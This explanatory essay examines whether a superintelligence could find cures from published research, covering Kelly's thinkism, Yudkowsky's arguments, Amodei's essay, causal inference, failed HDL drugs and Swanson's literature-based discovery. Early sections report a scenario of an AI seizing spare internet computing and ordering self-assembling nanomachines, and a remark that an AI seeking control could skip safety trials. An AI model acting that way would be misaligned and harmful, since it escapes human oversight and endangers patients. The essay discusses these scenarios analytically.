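# Could a superintelligence cure disease by reading the research literature?

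## What is claimed, and what does finding a cure involve?

A superintelligence is an AI system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, but people have argued for decades about what it could do for medicine, and how soon. Some writers expect it to produce cures within days or months, largely from what scientists have already published. Others think that missing data and the need for experiments and trials in patients would limit how fast medicine progressed, however well the system reasoned.

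The usual wording of the second view comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) wrote that no intelligence, however great, could understand the human body just by "reading all the known scientific literature" and thinking about it. He rejects the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, which he calls thinkism.

He was answering a story told by believers in the Singularity, a future point at which self-improving machines make progress so fast that nobody can picture beforehand what follows. In their story, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours. It spends a few more hours solving the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, which means predicting the shape that a given chain of amino acids will fold into. Then it e-mails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains. Two days later,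 FedEx delivers a set of proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly linked the story to an essay from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

The medical hopes came mainly from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* forecast intelligent nanorobots inside people's bodies and "vastly extended longevity". According to Kelly, Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 2045, when he would be 97 and machines could extend his life further.

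In the FedEx story, nobody tests anything. The laboratories only manufacture the parts, which work the first time. Kelly makes two independent objections. The first is that the data do not exist yet. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that biologists are nowhere near having the data to solve ageing. Someone would still have to collect those data even if experiments took no time. The second is that experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. An AI that knew exactly which experiment to run would still have to wait for the result.

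Kelly also concedes that a super AI would undoubtedly speed up science, he hopes significantly, and he expects it to ask questions no human would ask. But he denies that much would happen the next day, or in the next year. His conclusion, "you can relax", goes further than his argument supports. A cure that took ten years of experiments instead of two days of thinking would still be very quick, since a single drug commonly takes longer than that to develop.

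### Three different claims

Much of the quarrel since 2008 comes from people defending one claim while their critics attack another. At least three are in circulation.

- The reading-only claim: published knowledge plus enough reasoning would yield cures without new experiments.
- Reading plus computation: the system may also simulate proteins, cells or perhaps whole bodies, but it still does no laboratory work.
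- The experiment-directing claim: a superintelligence that chooses and runs experiments would make science much faster.

The last claim is the weakest of the three and so the easiest to defend, but evidence for it is not evidence for the other two. Kelly's famous sentence disputes the reading-only claim, which few people seem to defend in its pure form. The closest his essay comes to quoting a defender is a remark from the Singularity Institute that even humans could probably solve the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. On the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, one commenter took "superintelligence" to mean a mind able to do more or less whatever it wants "by sheer thinkism", and learned that this was the standard usage there. A comment thread is weak evidence of what a community believes, but it suggests that Kelly was not inventing his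 opponents.

The FedEx story is an example of the claim about reading plus computation, with one delivery at the end. Kelly later rejected that claim too. His 2017 essay repeats the argument against thinkism and adds that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that people still have to check it against the real thing, which takes calendar time. He accepts that simulations help researchers choose the most promising paths.

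His critics mostly defend the experiment-directing claim. *Think Twice* (2013) grants that experiments are necessary, and that understanding biology has taken many millions of them. It then argues that a superintelligence could run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and could choose better ones, so that ten might do the work of a thousand. It is agnostic about whether reading alone would be enough. It says that present biological knowledge may already be sufficient to develop therapies for the damage of ageing, but that people who are not superintelligent have no way to tell. That is fair, but because nobody can check this possibility, it gives little reason to expect a cure from reading alone.

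In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They address the same objection in a page of the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology a thousand times faster, because they would have to wait for experimental results. But they argue that thinking can partly replace testing. A good enough reasoner may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer. If they don't, it may find a quicker test, or build a device that works whichever way the open question turns out. So they hold a strong version of the experiment-directing claim, and they hold the reading-only claim for some problems. It matters a great deal here which problems those are, and their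 main example of existing data being enough is Einstein's theory of gravity, not a disease.

### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, tried in October 2024 to find a position between the extremes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, since intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that real-world data and social obstacles limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. (Kelly, who expects science to speed up, does not quite hold that second view either.)

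Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, order materials and give people instructions. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition perhaps requires a little less of each copy than the definition of superintelligence above, but the number of copies makes up some of the difference.

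That definition includes directing experiments, so Amodei's forecasts are not evidence about whether reading is enough. He means a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments, with lab robots or by telling humans what to do, as a professor would with graduate students. He writes that the most common misconception he meets is that he means a tool for analysing data. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a commentary on his essay, concludes that such a system would not simply know how to cure cancer, because intelligence is more about searching than having facts. Amodei does give some support to the case for reading. He thinks hundreds of discoveries are waiting for scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know, but he means discoveries such as new laboratory techniques, which are still a long way from a finished cure.

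To judge what would hold the country of geniuses back, Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more progress a little more intelligence produces when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and he lists five things that could similarly limit the gains from intelligence. The first is the speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own rate, and researchers cannot design some experiments until they have the results of earlier ones (serial dependence). The second is the need for data, without which more intelligence may not help. The third is intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, where small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power lets one predict only slightly further ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as legal requirements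 on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. The fifth is physical law, which limits things like how fast anything can travel and how little energy computing can use. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these over time, for instance by inventing experiments that let researchers learn from cells what they could previously learn only from live animals, but he treats physical law as absolute.

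Kelly could accept most of that list. Amodei also uses Kelly's example of the collider, to illustrate missing data. He doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The two mainly disagree about how much of science consists of thinking. Kelly says it is "maybe even a small part". Amodei believes that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that a few very able people make most of these discoveries. If he is right, adding able minds should speed up progress enormously, and he guesses at least tenfold. Neither man has measured how much of science is thinking. Amodei gives reasons for his guess, such as the 25 years between biologists first learning of CRISPR in bacteria and using it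 to edit genes, while Kelly mostly relies on examples of questions that thought alone could not settle.

### From an idea to a medicine

A new drug usually takes ten to fifteen years from the choice of a target to approval, and the basic research behind the target may be decades older. The durations below are rough norms and vary a lot between diseases.

| Step | What people do | What they learn | Typical time |
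|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Biologists look for a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that drives the disease. Statins, for example, block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. | Whether changing this molecule would change the disease, or whether it only accompanies it | No fixed time: often years, sometimes decades |
| Finding a molecule | Chemists screen large collections of compounds or design new ones, then alter the best over many rounds. | Whether anything acts on the target strongly and selectively enough to make a drug | 2 to 5 years |
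| Tests in cells | Researchers add the compound to cells in a dish, usually while the chemistry is still going on. | Whether it works inside a living cell, and whether it poisons healthy ones | Days to weeks per experiment |
| Tests in animals | Researchers dose healthy animals, and animals with a version of the disease. | How a body absorbs and breaks down the compound, what dose does harm, and whether the disease improves | Months per experiment, 1 to 2 years in all |
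| Phase 1 trial | Doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. | Which doses humans tolerate | 1 to 2 years |
| Phase 2 trial | Doctors treat up to a few hundred patients. | Whether there are signs of an effect on the disease, and at what dose | About 2 years |
| Phase 3 trial | Doctors treat hundreds or thousands of patients and compare them with others on a placebo or the standard treatment. | Whether the benefit is real and outweighs the harms, including some of the rarer ones | 2 to 4 years |
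| Approval | A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, examines the evidence. | Whether the drug may go on sale, and for whom | About 1 year |

Most of these steps come one after another, so a company that runs a hundred drug projects side by side does not make any single project shorter. The later steps exist because a compound can do well in cells and in mice and then do nothing for patients.

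The reading-only claim is true only if a system could complete the first four rows of the table using published papers alone and correctly predict what the trials would find. Computation probably helps most with finding a molecule, where the task is to work out how one molecule fits another. The experiment-directing claim is that a superintelligence would still have to complete every row, but would do so faster or with fewer wasted attempts.

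For some diseases, the difficulty starts in the first row. Researchers have had a very hard time working out what causes Alzheimer's disease. Amodei is optimistic about it, and he expects the answer to come from new data gathered with better measurement tools. He does not suggest that somebody will find the cause by rereading the existing papers.

"Finding a cure by reading" could also mean either thinking of a treatment or establishing that it works and is safe. A superintelligence might name the right compound on its first day, but doctors and regulators would still have no good way to tell it from a wrong one, and perhaps neither would the system. Most of the years in the lower half of the table go into the second task.

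### Hopes and fears

People who hope for cures and people who fear a hostile AI are often reasoning about the same ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks, Amodei says that the level of AI that makes him worry for civilisation is the powerful AI he described when writing about its benefits, and he repeats the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, expect a superintelligence to explore molecular-scale machines that could go well beyond what biology has produced, and think the time needed for physical tests would probably not hinder it much. Kelly meant his essay to reassure people by arguing that if thought without experiment gets nowhere, a machine cannot remake the world overnight, for good or ill.

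The limits on finding a cure are only partly reassuring about an AI that wanted to take control. It would face the same slow cells and gaps in the data as one trying to cure cancer. But the trials in the table are there to protect patients, and an AI that did not care about patients could skip them.

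## How much can be deduced from data already collected?

The claim that a superintelligence could cure disease by reading alone assumes that scientists have collected far more evidence than they have understood. If they have, a much better reasoner could draw the conclusions they missed without new experiments. The best-known argument for this view is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008).

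The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Some brighten and some dim, so people record the changes as a string of ones and zeros, or bits. After about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the changes stop.

Scientists soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32, and that neighbouring groups resemble each other, as neighbouring points in a picture do. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and test how well the students' models predict the rest.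 Ten years later a second picture arrives. It is consistent with small movements of the objects in five dimensions and looks nothing like what the leading cellular automata predicted. After the third picture, the scientists have to make a major correction to their equations of motion. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

These people work out much of the physics of another universe from a few frames of video by spending ten years on each frame. The aliens who sent the video turn out to be not very intelligent, and the humans eventually get into their internet. The humans read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments in them than the aliens had. Then they build nanomachines in almost the same way as the AI in the FedEx story, which Kelly attacked in the same year, and again everything works the first time.

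Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time. In Newton's older theory, masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, because two give only a speed. Yudkowsky adds that one frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

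### The limits that Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can learn an unlimited amount from a finite amount of data. The main limit he gives is that one cannot expect a single bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next bit will be a 1, and the rest, with a total probability of 1 − p, predict a 0. A 1 has probability p and eliminates 1 − p of the probability, while a 0 has probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The average amount eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

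This limit is generous. Twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits. But most of those bits are redundant, and Yudkowsky notes that a redundant message can't carry more information than its compressed version. He also mentions in passing that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, which is the limit that matters most for medicine.

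His theoretical maximum is Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the data. You start with every possible program and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As data arrive, you discard the programs whose predictions were wrong.

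Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. The programs "repeat 01 forever" and "print 01 five times, then print only ones" both fit. The second is longer, so it started with less weight. Both predicted all ten digits, so the data have not changed the ratio of their weights. That ratio can't change until the eleventh digit is observed, where the first program predicts 0 and the second predicts 1.

Nobody could carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to run and some of them run forever without printing the next digit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can pick these out in advance. A real machine could only approximate the procedure, however intelligent it was. Yudkowsky uses it to show the upper limit on what can be deduced from data. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close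 to making efficient use of what it sees.

### The falling apple

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply grants that the first few frames of a falling apple would be very informative. From them a superintelligence could probably work out that there are objects, that they exist in three dimensions and that they can accelerate. But the gains shrink quickly, and the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

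What the webcam can't show is that masses attract each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The gravitational force between them is about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, or two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. If nothing but gravity acted on the apples for ten seconds, each would move by roughly a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure for this distance is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, but no webcam could detect either distance.)

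More video would not solve the problem. Averaging over many recordings removes the effect of random gusts, but two apples side by side also change the airflow around them, which could push them together every time. An observer who had never heard of air could not separate that push from gravity. As titotal points out, nobody does an experiment like Henry Cavendish's by accident. To measure the attraction between lead balls in 1798, Cavendish used large balls of about 160 kg and a torsion balance, a rod hanging from a thin wire that twists under very small forces. He also had to enclose the apparatus to keep out draughts.

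The webcam shows the apple accelerating downwards, but many theories predict that. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could carry some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object out of view that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Someone who guessed that masses attract still could not find out how the force changes with distance, because under Newton's law the pull grows by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre. Distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's would be much harder.

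The reply also tricks the reader with a picture of an apple and another of some grass. It later reveals that both came from animation software with neither theory of gravity in its code.

Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be a hypothesis, and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". titotal admits that this could mean only that the AI would come up with the equations, as mathematicians come up with geometries in 57 dimensions, but thinks the wording implies a deduction. If Yudkowsky meant only the weaker claim, most of the physics in titotal's reply doesn't count against it, because someone can agree that webcam footage isn't enough to tell which theory is right and still claim that the AI would consider both.

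One of titotal's rival explanations supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the observation that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. That two apples of different masses fall at the same rate is a clue to this, although titotal presents it as evidence against Newton. An extremely good mathematician might therefore get from the apples to Einstein's equations more naturally than titotal suggests.

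But the weaker claim is also much less significant. Solomonoff induction starts with every theory a computer could run, so it would include general relativity before seeing any frames. titotal says what matters is whether the AI could use what it learned from the frames to achieve anything. For that, it would need to know which theory to act on, and three frames would leave it with far too many.

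### When more data cannot help

The general issue is identifiability, which means whether any amount of the available kind of data could tell two hypotheses apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each hypothesis. If those probabilities are always the same, the ratio is always 1, so someone who starts with odds of three to one still has odds of three to one after a billion observations. A preference for simple theories can affect the starting odds, but the data can't correct those odds if they are wrong.

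This happens a great deal with questions about causes. Suppose researchers have records of people's blood and health. X = 1 means that a person has a high level of some protein, and Y = 1 means that the person has a certain disease. Half of the people have a high level, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Of those, 80% have the disease, while only 20% of the others do, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2. Out of every hundred people, the records show:

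| | Disease (Y = 1) | No disease (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| High protein (X = 1) | 40 | 10 |
| Low protein (X = 0) | 10 | 40 |

The protein may cause the disease, or the disease may raise the level of the protein. Half of the people in the table have the disease, and 80% of them have a high level of the protein, compared with only 20% of the healthy people. The second hypothesis therefore fits the same four numbers exactly, and a million more records of this kind would fit both hypotheses equally well.

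The hypotheses predict different results if someone changes the protein level on purpose. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the standard definition of such an intervention, in which setting X from outside cuts every influence that normally determines X and leaves everything else as it was. Setting X to 1 for everyone gives P(Y=1) = 0.8 if X causes Y, but leaves P(Y=1) at 0.5 if Y causes X. A drug that lowered the protein in everybody would cut the disease rate from 50% to 20% in the first case and have no effect on it in the second.

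Even a small trial would be informative. Suppose doctors lower the protein in a representative sample of twenty people and later find that four of them have the disease. That result is about 47 times more likely if the protein causes the disease than if the disease causes the protein.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine the effects of interventions, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts. Theorists distinguish three levels of question: what people observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened to a particular person if things had gone differently. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that a full answer at a higher level determines the answers at the levels below. But answering a question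 at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, according to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026).

There are two ways around this without a new experiment. One is to add assumptions. For instance, if you know that a person's protein level was fixed before the disease began, the disease can't have caused it (though something else may have caused both). Such assumptions are sometimes enough to calculate an intervention's effect from observations alone. Judea Pearl's front-door criterion covers certain cases in which a cause acts entirely through an intermediate step that researchers can measure. This is useful where an experiment would be unethical, as in studying how stress in pregnant women affects the fetus. But somebody has to know that the assumptions are true, and the same observations often can't establish that either.

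The other way is to use past interventions, which the medical literature is full of, from gene deletions in mice to trials in thousands of patients. So the theorem does not show that reading is useless, and a superintelligence that combined old experiments well could probably answer many unanswered causal questions. It could not answer those where no past experiment or safe assumption bears on the thing it wants to change.

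### HDL cholesterol

Cardiologists ran into this problem with HDL, or "good", cholesterol. For decades, studies found that people with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. HDL may protect the heart, or low HDL may just tend to accompany other things that damage it, such as smoking, obesity and diabetes. Researchers can correct for the factors they have measured, but they can't reliably correct for others.

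Drug companies bet on the first explanation. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL by about 70%, but in December 2006 the company stopped a trial of some 15,000 patients because more people were dying on the drug than without it. Roche gave up on dalcetrapib in 2012. Eli Lilly's evacetrapib more than doubled patients' HDL, but the company stopped its trial in 2015 because the drug was not preventing heart attacks. Merck's anacetrapib slightly reduced heart attacks in a trial published in 2017, but it also lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, which probably explains the benefit.

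One could argue that not all of these trials were needed, because genetic inheritance works something like a randomised trial. Parents pass on their gene variants to their children more or less at random. If a variant raises HDL and does nothing else that affects the heart, the people who inherit it are like patients randomly assigned to a lifetime of higher HDL. Researchers can compare their rate of heart attacks with everyone else's, without worrying that heart disease changed the genes. This method is called Mendelian randomisation.

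In 2012, an international team led by Benjamin Voight and Sekar Kathiresan tested whether HDL protects against heart attacks by studying a variant of one gene that raises HDL. They compared about 21,000 people who had had heart attacks with about 95,000 who had not. Carriers of the variant had practically the same risk as other people, though their risk should have been about 13% lower if HDL were as protective as the older studies implied. Similar comparisons for LDL do show an effect. People born with faulty copies of the PCSK9 gene have low LDL and unusually few heart attacks, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein later reduced heart attacks in trials.

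This is evidence that existing data can settle a causal question, and a superintelligence would presumably find many more chances to use the method. UK Biobank, for example, holds genetic and health records on about half a million people, and nobody has run every useful analysis of them. But Mendelian randomisation needs a genetic variant that alters the suspected cause without affecting the disease in any other way, and many drug targets may not have one. It also needs genetic studies of this size, which became practical only in the late 2000s, so even a superintelligence could not have done the same analysis with the data available in 2000.

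A genetic study also can't replace the trial of a particular drug. Torcetrapib raised patients' blood pressure through an effect unrelated to HDL. Pfizer could have learned from a study of HDL genes that raising HDL was unlikely to help, but not that torcetrapib would do harm.

### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

The best case for deduction from old data comes from physics, and it is the main example Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit. Newton's theory, even with the pull of the other planets included, leaves 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) of this shift per century unexplained. Astronomers knew of the discrepancy decades before Einstein explained it.

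In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune there. In 1859, he applied similar reasoning to Mercury and proposed another unseen body, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it does not exist. Both predictions came from the same kind of reasoning about the same kind of data, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find out which was right.

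Einstein first tackled Mercury in 1913 with Michele Besso, using a draft version of general relativity. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that the draft accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. In November 1915, Einstein's new equations gave all 43. His method of calculation was virtually the same as in 1913, according to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022). He needed better equations, not a new observation of Mercury, and a better physicist might have had them two years earlier. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares quite strongly.

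The famous test on new data came in May 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that its gravity bent their light by about as much as Einstein had predicted. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) defends the physicists who wanted such a test. Its author, a theoretical physicist, calls Mercury a very good "postdiction", since Einstein adjusted nothing to make the number fit, but argues that explaining a known result and predicting a new one carry different weight. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this rule a crutch for people who are prone to hindsight bias and to cheating. They argue that careful thinkers could already tell that Einstein was right, and that the eight-year wait for the eclipse held up no real progress. (The wait from the finished theory was three and a half years. They may be counting from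 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction that was only half the right size.)

In principle, old data can support a theory as strongly as new data, because Bayes' rule depends only on how probable each theory made an observation, not on when someone made it. In practice the date matters because people adjust their theories to fit what they already know. General relativity had no quantities to adjust, but a theory of a disease usually has dozens, and a clever enough theorist, human or not, can fit many such theories to the same published results. Correctly predicting new results is therefore much stronger evidence for a theory of a disease than fitting old ones.

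Einstein also started with much more than an apple. He had Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, his own special relativity, and careful measurements showing that objects of different materials fall at the same rate, all of which rested on other people's experiments. His work is therefore a fair model for the claim that a superintelligence could make discoveries by reading alone, but it offers little support for the claim about the webcam.

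### Can a machine make the same step?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models could not have discovered general relativity as Einstein did. He argues that there were too few observations for anyone to reach the theory by generalising from them, so Einstein had to leap to new assumptions and then work out what followed. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly work out the consequences but not make the leap. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he does think models can make an easier kind of leap, choosing the best explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does with symptoms. Finding an unknown cause of a disease may require the harder kind.

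An independent researcher trained a language model only on text from before 1900, then gave it clues to later discoveries, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*). Another team's model, meant to know nothing after 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because later material had slipped into its training data. These models are small, so their failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

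Two experiments with planetary orbits are more instructive because they test whether a model that predicts well has also found the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Each sample of solar systems gave a different, nonsensical law of gravity. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they used a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

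*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of the trouble came from how the model had been set up. After fixing some technical faults, the researchers varied how many past positions the model could use. With a hundred, it internally represented the shape of the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton, but with only two it represented the force, as Newton did. Both versions learned from the same kind of orbits, and the version with the longer history made more accurate predictions. The researchers got Newton's law by assuming that the next position depends only on the immediate past, and they recognised it because they already knew what to look for. If they had simply chosen the more accurate version, they would have got Kepler's ellipse instead.

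A superintelligence might well make the right assumption unaided, since Newton did. This kind of guess works well in physics because the basic laws are short and apply everywhere. But much of biology consists of accidents of evolution that no short law implies. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it takes up to six billion bits to write down. Nobody could have derived that sequence from the laws of physics, so biologists had to read it from DNA. They have published it, so a superintelligence would have it from the start. To learn facts of the same kind that nobody has measured, such as how a particular person's tumour will respond to a new compound, it would need either a very good simulation or an experiment.

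## Have treatments been found by connecting published papers?

Facts that biologists have already measured can go unused if nobody combines them. Suppose one group of researchers publishes evidence that A affects B, and a group in a different field publishes evidence that B affects C. Both papers are public, but if nobody reads both, nobody knows that A might affect C. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". Looking for them is called literature-based discovery, and it is the nearest thing to a practical test of the reading-only claim so far.

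Swanson's first example, in 1986, was fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. In people with Raynaud's, cold or stress makes the small arteries in the fingers and toes close up, and the fingers turn white and numb. Papers about the syndrome reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and platelets (the cell fragments that start clots) that stuck together too easily. Papers about diet reported that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky and helps arteries relax. Swanson found nobody who had connected these findings, and he proposed that fish oil might help.

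In 1988 Swanson proposed that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine, and gave eleven separate connections between the two. For example, a wave of disturbed electrical activity spreads slowly across the brain in some migraines, and researchers who were not studying migraine had found that low magnesium makes such waves easier to set off. *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery*, by Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik, reports that he analysed 65 articles about migraine and 63 about magnesium. No article contained both halves of a connection, and no article from either group cited one from the other. A few earlier papers had discussed magnesium and migraine together, but hardly anyone had followed up the idea.

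### The ABC method

Swanson worked out his early examples largely by reading. He and Neil Smalheiser later developed Arrowsmith, a program that does part of the work. With magnesium as A and migraine as C, the procedure goes like this:

1. The user searches Medline, the main index of medical papers, for anything that deals with both A and C. If there is already a lot, the connection isn't new.
2. The user collects the papers on A and the papers on C separately.
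3. Arrowsmith lists every word or phrase that occurs in titles from both collections, leaving out very common words. These are the B-terms. Magnesium and migraine had 1,410 of them in the papers published before 1988.
4. The program ranks the B-terms, so that the user can ignore the least promising.
5. Someone who knows the subject looks at the titles behind each remaining term, reads the papers that seem relevant and decides whether there is a real argument.

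The ranking uses the subject headings that Medline's indexers give each paper. If the magnesium papers containing the word "ischaemia" (poor blood supply) are about the heart and the migraine papers containing it are about the brain, the word is probably not much of a connection. A B-term that occurs in m magnesium titles and n migraine titles scores 100 × h / (m × n), where h is the number of subject headings the two sets of papers have in common. A word found in four magnesium titles and five migraine titles, with three headings in common, scores 100 × 3 / (4 × 5) = 15. Vague words turn up in many titles, so they tend to get low scores.

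Swanson and colleagues already knew that 43 of the 1,410 terms pointed to one of the eleven connections. When they dropped every term that scored below 1, 466 terms remained, including about 35 of the 43 and at least one for each connection. A user would therefore have to look at about 13 terms, instead of 33, to find each useful one. That saves a lot of work, but the last step still needs an expert, because titles give only a hint of the papers' arguments.

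This is the closed form of the method, in which the user starts with both A and C and looks for a connection. In the open form, the user starts with only the disease, finds B-terms in the papers about it, and then searches for substances that affect any of them. The open form is much closer to looking for a cure, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. If a disease has 1,000 B-terms and each leads to 1,000 substances, there are a million chains, though many will end at the same substance.

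Even a perfect search could suggest treatments that don't work, because A can change B, and B can be correlated with C, without A changing C. For example, the method would have recommended torcetrapib, Pfizer's failed HDL drug. Swanson claimed only to produce hypotheses worth testing, and both of his were later tested in trials.

### What happened in the trials

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules of fish oil or olive oil a day. The researchers cooled the patients' fingers in water and timed how long the blood flow took to stop. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31.3 minutes to 46.5.

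The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind not caused by another disease. Five of 11 such patients on fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold-water test at one of their later visits, compared with one of nine on olive oil. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance. If the oil made no difference and six of the 20 patients were going to stop having attacks anyway, at least five of those six would be in the fish-oil group by chance about one time in eight.

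In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) presented the trial's preliminary report as support for his method. The report gives it some support, but the Albany group may well have had the idea without Swanson, since Kremer had already been testing fish oil on rheumatoid arthritis. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's. Doctors usually advise patients to keep warm and not to smoke. If that isn't enough, they prescribe drugs such as nifedipine, which relaxes the arteries.

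Magnesium has had many more trials, with mixed results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients took magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the last four weeks, attacks were 41.6% less frequent than before treatment in the magnesium group and 15.8% less frequent in the placebo group. In *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996), researchers planned to treat 150 patients but stopped after an early analysis of 69 found no benefit, with ten patients responding in each group. The two trials used different magnesium salts, and the unsuccessful one gave a slightly lower dose and measured success differently. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, or it might be due to chance.

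Pooling the trials has not settled whether magnesium helps with migraine. *Effects of Intravenous and Oral Magnesium on Reducing Migraine* (2016) combined ten trials of oral magnesium, with 789 participants, and found that it substantially reduced the frequency and intensity of attacks. But some of those trials had not properly randomized patients. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, used stricter criteria for including trials. They estimated that magnesium prevents 0.82 attacks a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 fewer attacks to 0.13 more, so it may prevent none. They also estimated that it reduced the severity of attacks by 3.56 points on a ten-point scale, but that estimate was very uncertain too.

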